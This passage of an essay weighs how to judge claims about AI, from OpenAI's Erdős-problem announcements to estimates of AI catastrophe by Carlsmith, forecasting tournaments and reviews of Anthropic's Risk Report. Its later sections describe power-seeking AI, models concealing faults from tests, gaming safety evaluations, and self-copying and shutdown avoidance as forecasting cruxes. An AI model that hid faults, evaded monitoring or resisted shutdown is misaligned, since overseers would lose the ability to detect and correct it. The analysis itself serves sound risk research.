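The right count is probably closer to three than six. The lack of a test, the lack of a concrete account, the distance in time and the lack of personal experience all follow largely from the fact that the warning is about machines nobody has built. A true warning about such machines would have had the same four features. A new cue is evidence against a claim only to the extent that it is more common among false claims than among true ones that already share the earlier cues. Once the first of these four has been counted, the other three may be hardly any more common among the false claims.

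People who believe the warnings can make the same mistake when they cite a list of worried experts, because ten professors who found the same book convincing are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Two claims from one company

Claims about what AI can already do are easier to settle, and two such claims by OpenAI are unusually similar. Both concern questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website.

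In October 2025, a mathematician named Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the Erdős problems site when he came across a problem that looked too easy to be open. ChatGPT found him a paper that had solved it. Howlett (2026) recounts in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more. Sellke posted that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

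Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the head of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing".

Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a finer grid that gives

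n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. The second part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is fixed and never shrinks. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. A factor of n^0.014 doesn't reach ten until n has 72 digits, but that is enough to make the conjecture false.

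Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Bloom, had exposed the October claim. Another, Tim Gowers, wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to a leading journal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

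| Cue | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | OpenAI staff | OpenAI |
| Commercial interest | Strong | Strong |
| Subject | Ten little-known Erdős problems | One famous Erdős problem |
| Prevailing expert opinion | Not much, on problems this obscure | The conjecture was true |
| New proof published with the claim | No | Yes |
| Outside experts checked it first | No | Yes |

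The first four rows give some reason to prefer the October claim and none to prefer the May one. The May claim was true, but it was more surprising and came from a company that had just embarrassed itself on the same subject. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* called the claim a test of OpenAI's credibility. Sébastien Bubeck, whose posts had contributed to the October confusion, also described the May result to The Washington Post.

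Only the last two rows distinguish the claims. Both take a minute to look up, so they are also surface cues, but they are useful because someone else had already done the slow work.

A single pair chosen for being so well matched proves little by itself, but a second pair from the same website supports the same conclusion, and neither claim in it came from a company. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had got from an AI model. He believed it was the first of its kind. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. By 4 January, the two friends had a solution to Problem 728, again from an AI model. A proof-checking program confirmed it, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

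### What a cue depends on

Some cues would be hard to produce if the claim were false. False claims very rarely have a proof that nine sceptical experts have accepted, for example. Other cues depend on the speaker and look much the same whether the claim is true or false. A company with something to sell backs most claims about new AI models, including the false ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a cue accompanies true claims than false ones.

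A claim deserves less weight when its source has a commercial interest in it, but that interest is rarely enough reason to reject it. Epoch AI measured a lower FrontierMath score for o3 than OpenAI had reported, but even the lower score was far above the previous record of 2 per cent. The leaders of AI companies, who have the most to gain, also did better than most forecasters in Todd's comparison.

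Confidence and polish are now close to useless as cues. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set AI models ten problems from their own unpublished work. Lauren Williams, one of the eleven, told Howlett that a model will produce a solution 90 per cent of the time and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt looked at many of the results and found them largely bogus. Length is no better as a cue. Bloom complains of papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read, in which an AI model has generated the proof, checked it and written it up. The check is not an independent test, though it looks like one, because the person making the claim controls it.

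Cues that depend on the truth have gaps too, because each covers only part of a claim.

| Cue | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that experts or a program have checked | The reasoning is valid | Whether someone had solved the problem before |
| A test by outsiders on unpublished questions | The model didn't memorise the answers | Whether the questions resemble real work |
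| Another team gets the same result | The first result wasn't luck | Whether it holds in other settings |

The October claim and the one about Problem 333 were wrong to call the problems "unsolved", not wrong in their mathematics, and no proof-checker can test whether a problem is unsolved. The February organisers had made sure that the models they tried couldn't find existing answers, but they still missed a partial proof in an archived copy of one organiser's own website.

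A cue can also lose its value once people aim for it. If journals required p-values below 0.005, researchers would find ways to produce them, and the rule that matched the markets on 103 older findings would probably become less accurate. An outside test is less vulnerable to this because the claimant doesn't set the questions.

### When a quick look is enough

Krueger started from the premise that nobody has time to study every claim, and a rough screen is good enough for deciding what to read. A mistake does little harm, and a good claim that someone skips will usually be made again with better evidence.

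A claim that passes a surface check may still be too unreliable to act on. Of the 49 findings with a p-value below 0.005, 14 failed to replicate. Suppose a laboratory plans a £200,000 project that would be wasted if the original finding were wrong. At that failure rate, the expected loss is about £57,000, so the laboratory should pay £10,000 for a replication first. The markets' predictions of failure were much more accurate than their predictions of success, with 28 of 31 correct compared with 47 of 72.

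High stakes are therefore one reason to look deeper, and a conflict between cues about the source and cues about the evidence is another. If a company with a poor record publishes a complete proof and names the people who checked it, the proof is still worth reading. A large claim from a trusted source deserves the same attention when the source offers nothing to check.

A change in AI itself is harder to notice. In February 2026 Howlett wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math", and Litt told him that every individual result had been vastly overhyped. Both had good grounds, since AI's results until then had mostly been literature searches and solutions to minor problems. Three months later Litt was one of the nine mathematicians who confirmed the unit distance result. A reader who still dismissed such claims because of their past record would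 have been using a base rate that was no longer correct.

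## What can either method say about the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Nobody can check a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, whereas mathematicians could check OpenAI's unit distance proof within weeks. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the outcome will provide little evidence of which forecasters were good.

In 2023 a group of people worried about AI put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. If the world reaches 2100 safely, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88 per cent, only 1.25 times the worried group's 80 per cent. Someone who had found both groups equally credible should then favour the sceptics by just 56 to 44. For estimates of 3 and 0.4 per cent, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*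 discusses, survival would be almost no evidence about which was more accurate.

Forecasters also mean different things by "catastrophe". Some estimate the chance that nearly everyone dies, and others estimate the chance that people permanently lose control of their future, which could happen without killing them.

Without outcomes to score forecasts against, a forecaster can still check whether a method gives stable answers and how accurately its users have forecast questions that are now settled.

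### Reference classes

Base rates work well when there are similar past cases. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of severe natural plagues, which have struck in about one century in four. That implies roughly a 20 per cent chance of another by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, experts put the chance at 8 per cent and superforecasters put it at 4 per cent. Both estimates are reasonable if modern medicine lowers the risk.

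AI has no such record, so the forecaster has to choose a reference class. One candidate is technologies that people feared would end humanity, none of which has. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, an event that has never happened in n cases has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. That gives 4.5 per cent for 20 past scares and 0.5 per cent for 200, so the estimate depends on how many scares the forecaster lists. The count of extinctions also had to be zero, because nobody would have survived one to record it.

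A forecaster could also take a base rate from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Australia lost nearly nine-tenths of its genera of large mammals, while Africa, where humans evolved, lost about a fifth. Scientists still dispute how much of this the climate caused. Most small mammals survived, so a forecaster who counts all mammals gets a much lower extinction rate than one who counts only large ones.

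The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers a version of this argument in which humans control chimpanzees' fate because humans are more intelligent. He finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can choose how to build and train AI.

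A forecaster could also look at what happened when one human society met a more powerful one. European states have ruled most of the world's land at some time since 1500. They destroyed some small peoples completely, but most of the peoples they ruled survived and eventually regained power. This reference class suggests a high chance of losing control and a low chance of extinction. Both estimates may be too low, because conquerors usually wanted subjects to tax and employ, and an advanced AI might not need any.

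Averaging the classes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster takes a rate of 0.1 per cent from technology scares and 50 per cent from the fate of large mammals. If she gives the mammals 1 per cent of the weight, her answer is 0.6 per cent. At 10 per cent of the weight it is 5.1 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is 10.1 per cent. Her answer depends almost entirely on that weight, which comes from her own judgement of how much a future AI would resemble a new species.

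### Six premises and 5 per cent

Carlsmith's own estimate uses decomposition. It concerns AI systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. He split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

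| Premise | Probability | Product so far | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | More specialised systems might do the same work |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Tests may reveal most of the problems first |
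| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may have prompted a response |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may manage to contain it |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Carlsmith thought he should add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't fit all six premises. Just over a year later, in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to double their product. Raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent gives 10.4 per cent. Someone who now considers the first two premises nearly certain, given what AI can do and how much companies are spending on it, also gets about 10 per cent from his other four figures.

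The next table shows the result of giving all six premises the same probability.

| Probability of each premise | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

Few people can tell whether they are 80 or 90 per cent sure of a claim about the 2060s, yet the difference doubles the answer. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He said he offered the numbers mainly to help people disagree productively. They do help, because a critic can say which premise she rejects, which she couldn't do if he had given only a final figure of 5 per cent.

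### Does multiplying stages make the answer too low?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that this method can make almost anything look unlikely. His example is a 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74 per cent.

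Yudkowsky sees three errors behind such results. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total, and anyone who wants a low number is tempted to add more stages.

A simple model shows how large the first error can be. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 20 per cent chance. Before the contest, his chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying that across six stages gives 1.6 per cent. But a candidate who keeps passing stages is probably a strong one, so the true chance of passing all six is 13 per cent. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 64 per cent, which is much closer to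 the markets' figure than to Silver's.

Carlsmith knew of the objection. His probabilities are conditional, as Yudkowsky requires, though he accepts that he may not have imagined the earlier premises vividly enough. To check whether the number of steps mattered, he also wrote a version with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. The check is weak because he already had the first answer in mind and tried to keep his figures consistent.

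He also points out that using fewer stages can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do need many. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post made similar replies. One objected that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss an argument because it has stages, without finding a mistake in it. Another recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used the method all the time.

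The number of stages is partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a closely related argument with a separate step for whether AI systems know that they are AI systems and can tell training from real use. Astral Codex Ten divides extinction into three steps: people build human-level AI, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. If the second step covers only an AI already able to kill everyone, the third becomes certain by definition.

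When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several stages, the result depends more on which outcome they split into stages than on the number of stages. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for people to stay in control, and gives each an 80 per cent chance. The probability of success is then 26 per cent and the probability of disaster 74 per cent. If they instead list six things that must all go wrong for a disaster to happen, and give each the same 80 per cent chance, the probability of disaster is 26 per cent. Multiplying stages therefore has no fixed bias towards optimism or alarm, because it lowers the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster splits up.

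Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a small probability reached by multiplying middling ones, but it doesn't show that 5 per cent is too low. Trump's nomination is one case, chosen after it had surprised people, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. Neither he nor his critics offered the scored collection of multi-stage forecasts needed to settle the question.

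### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose short-range forecasts appeared earlier, was meant to produce a more reliable estimate by having skilled people argue. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts, mostly from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

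| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match human intelligence by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only to 1 per cent, still a third of the experts' figure.

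People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. The AI estimates may therefore reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is as much as any analysis of AI.

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community unusually concerned about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought that 59 questions were too many for anyone to argue about properly. These problems make the estimates less reliable, but we can't tell from them whether the estimates are too high or too low.

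The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but it was his opinion rather than a test result. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be large enough to explain the gap between the two groups.

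The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 with their views on long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. On many of the questions, participants could score well by predicting that little would change, so the questions are a poor test of judgement about unprecedented events. Still, the result weakens the common argument that superforecasters' low risk estimates deserve extra trust because of their records.

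### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI worked together for eight weeks on forecasts of extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31.

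The worried group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the project. Three of the six worried experts who became less worried credited the attention that politicians and the public paid to AI after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

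Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. In effect they were looking for cues. The institute gives an example of how much a useful one might move a worried expert. She starts at 25 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer will be reassuring. If it is, she drops to 6.2 per cent, and otherwise she rises to 29.7. These must average out to her present estimate:

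0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

Either way she remains far above a sceptic at 0.12.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 per cent. Economic growth and progress on most AI abilities were weaker cruxes, though people often argue about them. The worried experts wanted to know about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of power-seeking AI or of new lethal technologies. A tally built from one side's best cues would therefore do little to persuade the other.

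The groups also preferred different methods, so the project couldn't use either one as a neutral way to settle their disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that long theoretical arguments help with forecasting. The worried experts started from what humans had done to other species and gave more weight to arguments with several steps.

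The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the worried group gave a probability of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. The worried group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450, so much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about timing.

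Some sceptics also considered their own estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A 0.12 per cent chance of losing eight billion people equals about ten million expected deaths.

Someone who trusts both groups equally might average their forecasts, but the result depends on the formula. The plain average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is 10 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as in the extremising formula given earlier, gives 1.7 per cent. The two averages were almost equally accurate on Bridgewater's ordinary forecasting questions. Here they differ sixfold, and no past results show which is better for probabilities this far apart.

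### Questions that have answers

Some disagreements about AI risk will be easier to settle. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists, while the experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, the evidence would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. That would test their views on how fast AI improves, but would leave open whether AI with human abilities would be dangerous.

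In a study published in July 2025, the institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters how likely people were to cause a pandemic that killed more than 100,000, and how much AI could raise that risk. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 suggested that it may already have done so.

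The experts underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, as in many of the surveys described earlier. Their fivefold increase in risk, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year, is much harder to test, because 20 months without such a pandemic would be likely at either rate. The chance is 99.5 per cent at the lower rate and 97.5 per cent at the higher.

Trials in which people attempt biological tasks with and without AI provide more direct evidence about the risk of a pandemic than test scores do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such trials had given concerning results and that the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending Anthropic's safety record, so he had a reason to stress the danger, and we can't tell whether the blocked attempts would have worked.

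In a 2025 pilot, Malcolm Murray and colleagues tried the same approach for hacking. They gave experts information from Cybench, the hacking benchmark, and asked them to use it to estimate probabilities of harm. This makes one input measurable, but experts must still judge how solving set problems translates into damaging a real company. The AI Digest survey asked about companies' own risk ratings, which are also easy to check, but these record what a company decided, not how much harm followed.

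### A weak argument for a plausible conclusion

The most detailed recent analyses concern models that already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues over dozens of pages that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by undermining human oversight. It separates known faults from unknown ones, and faults that affect everything a model does from those that appear only in certain situations. It then combines eight claims, including that known faults would do little harm and that Anthropic would probably catch a problem in time. It states these claims in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of probabilities.

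Several of the eight depend on the first, which is that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and tests would find such a fault nine times in ten. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 1.1 per cent. If the model can hide the fault well enough that tests would find it only one time in five, the chance falls only to 8.2 per cent. One mistake about concealment would weaken many of the report's reassurances at once, just as one mistake about Trump's strength affected all six of Silver's stages.

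Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

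METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much greater access and reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

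If the true risk is low, a careful report and a careless one can both reach that conclusion, so a correct conclusion doesn't show that the analysis was sound. The difference between the reports would show only if a model were dangerous. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on safety tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

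Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of its safeguards or training. So although their report was detailed, their judgement rested largely on one cue. That cue is sensible because a system that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its goals, and outsiders can test abilities more easily than intentions. But it works only while abilities stay limited, and at the doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, the length of task that AI can finish grows about tenfold in a year.
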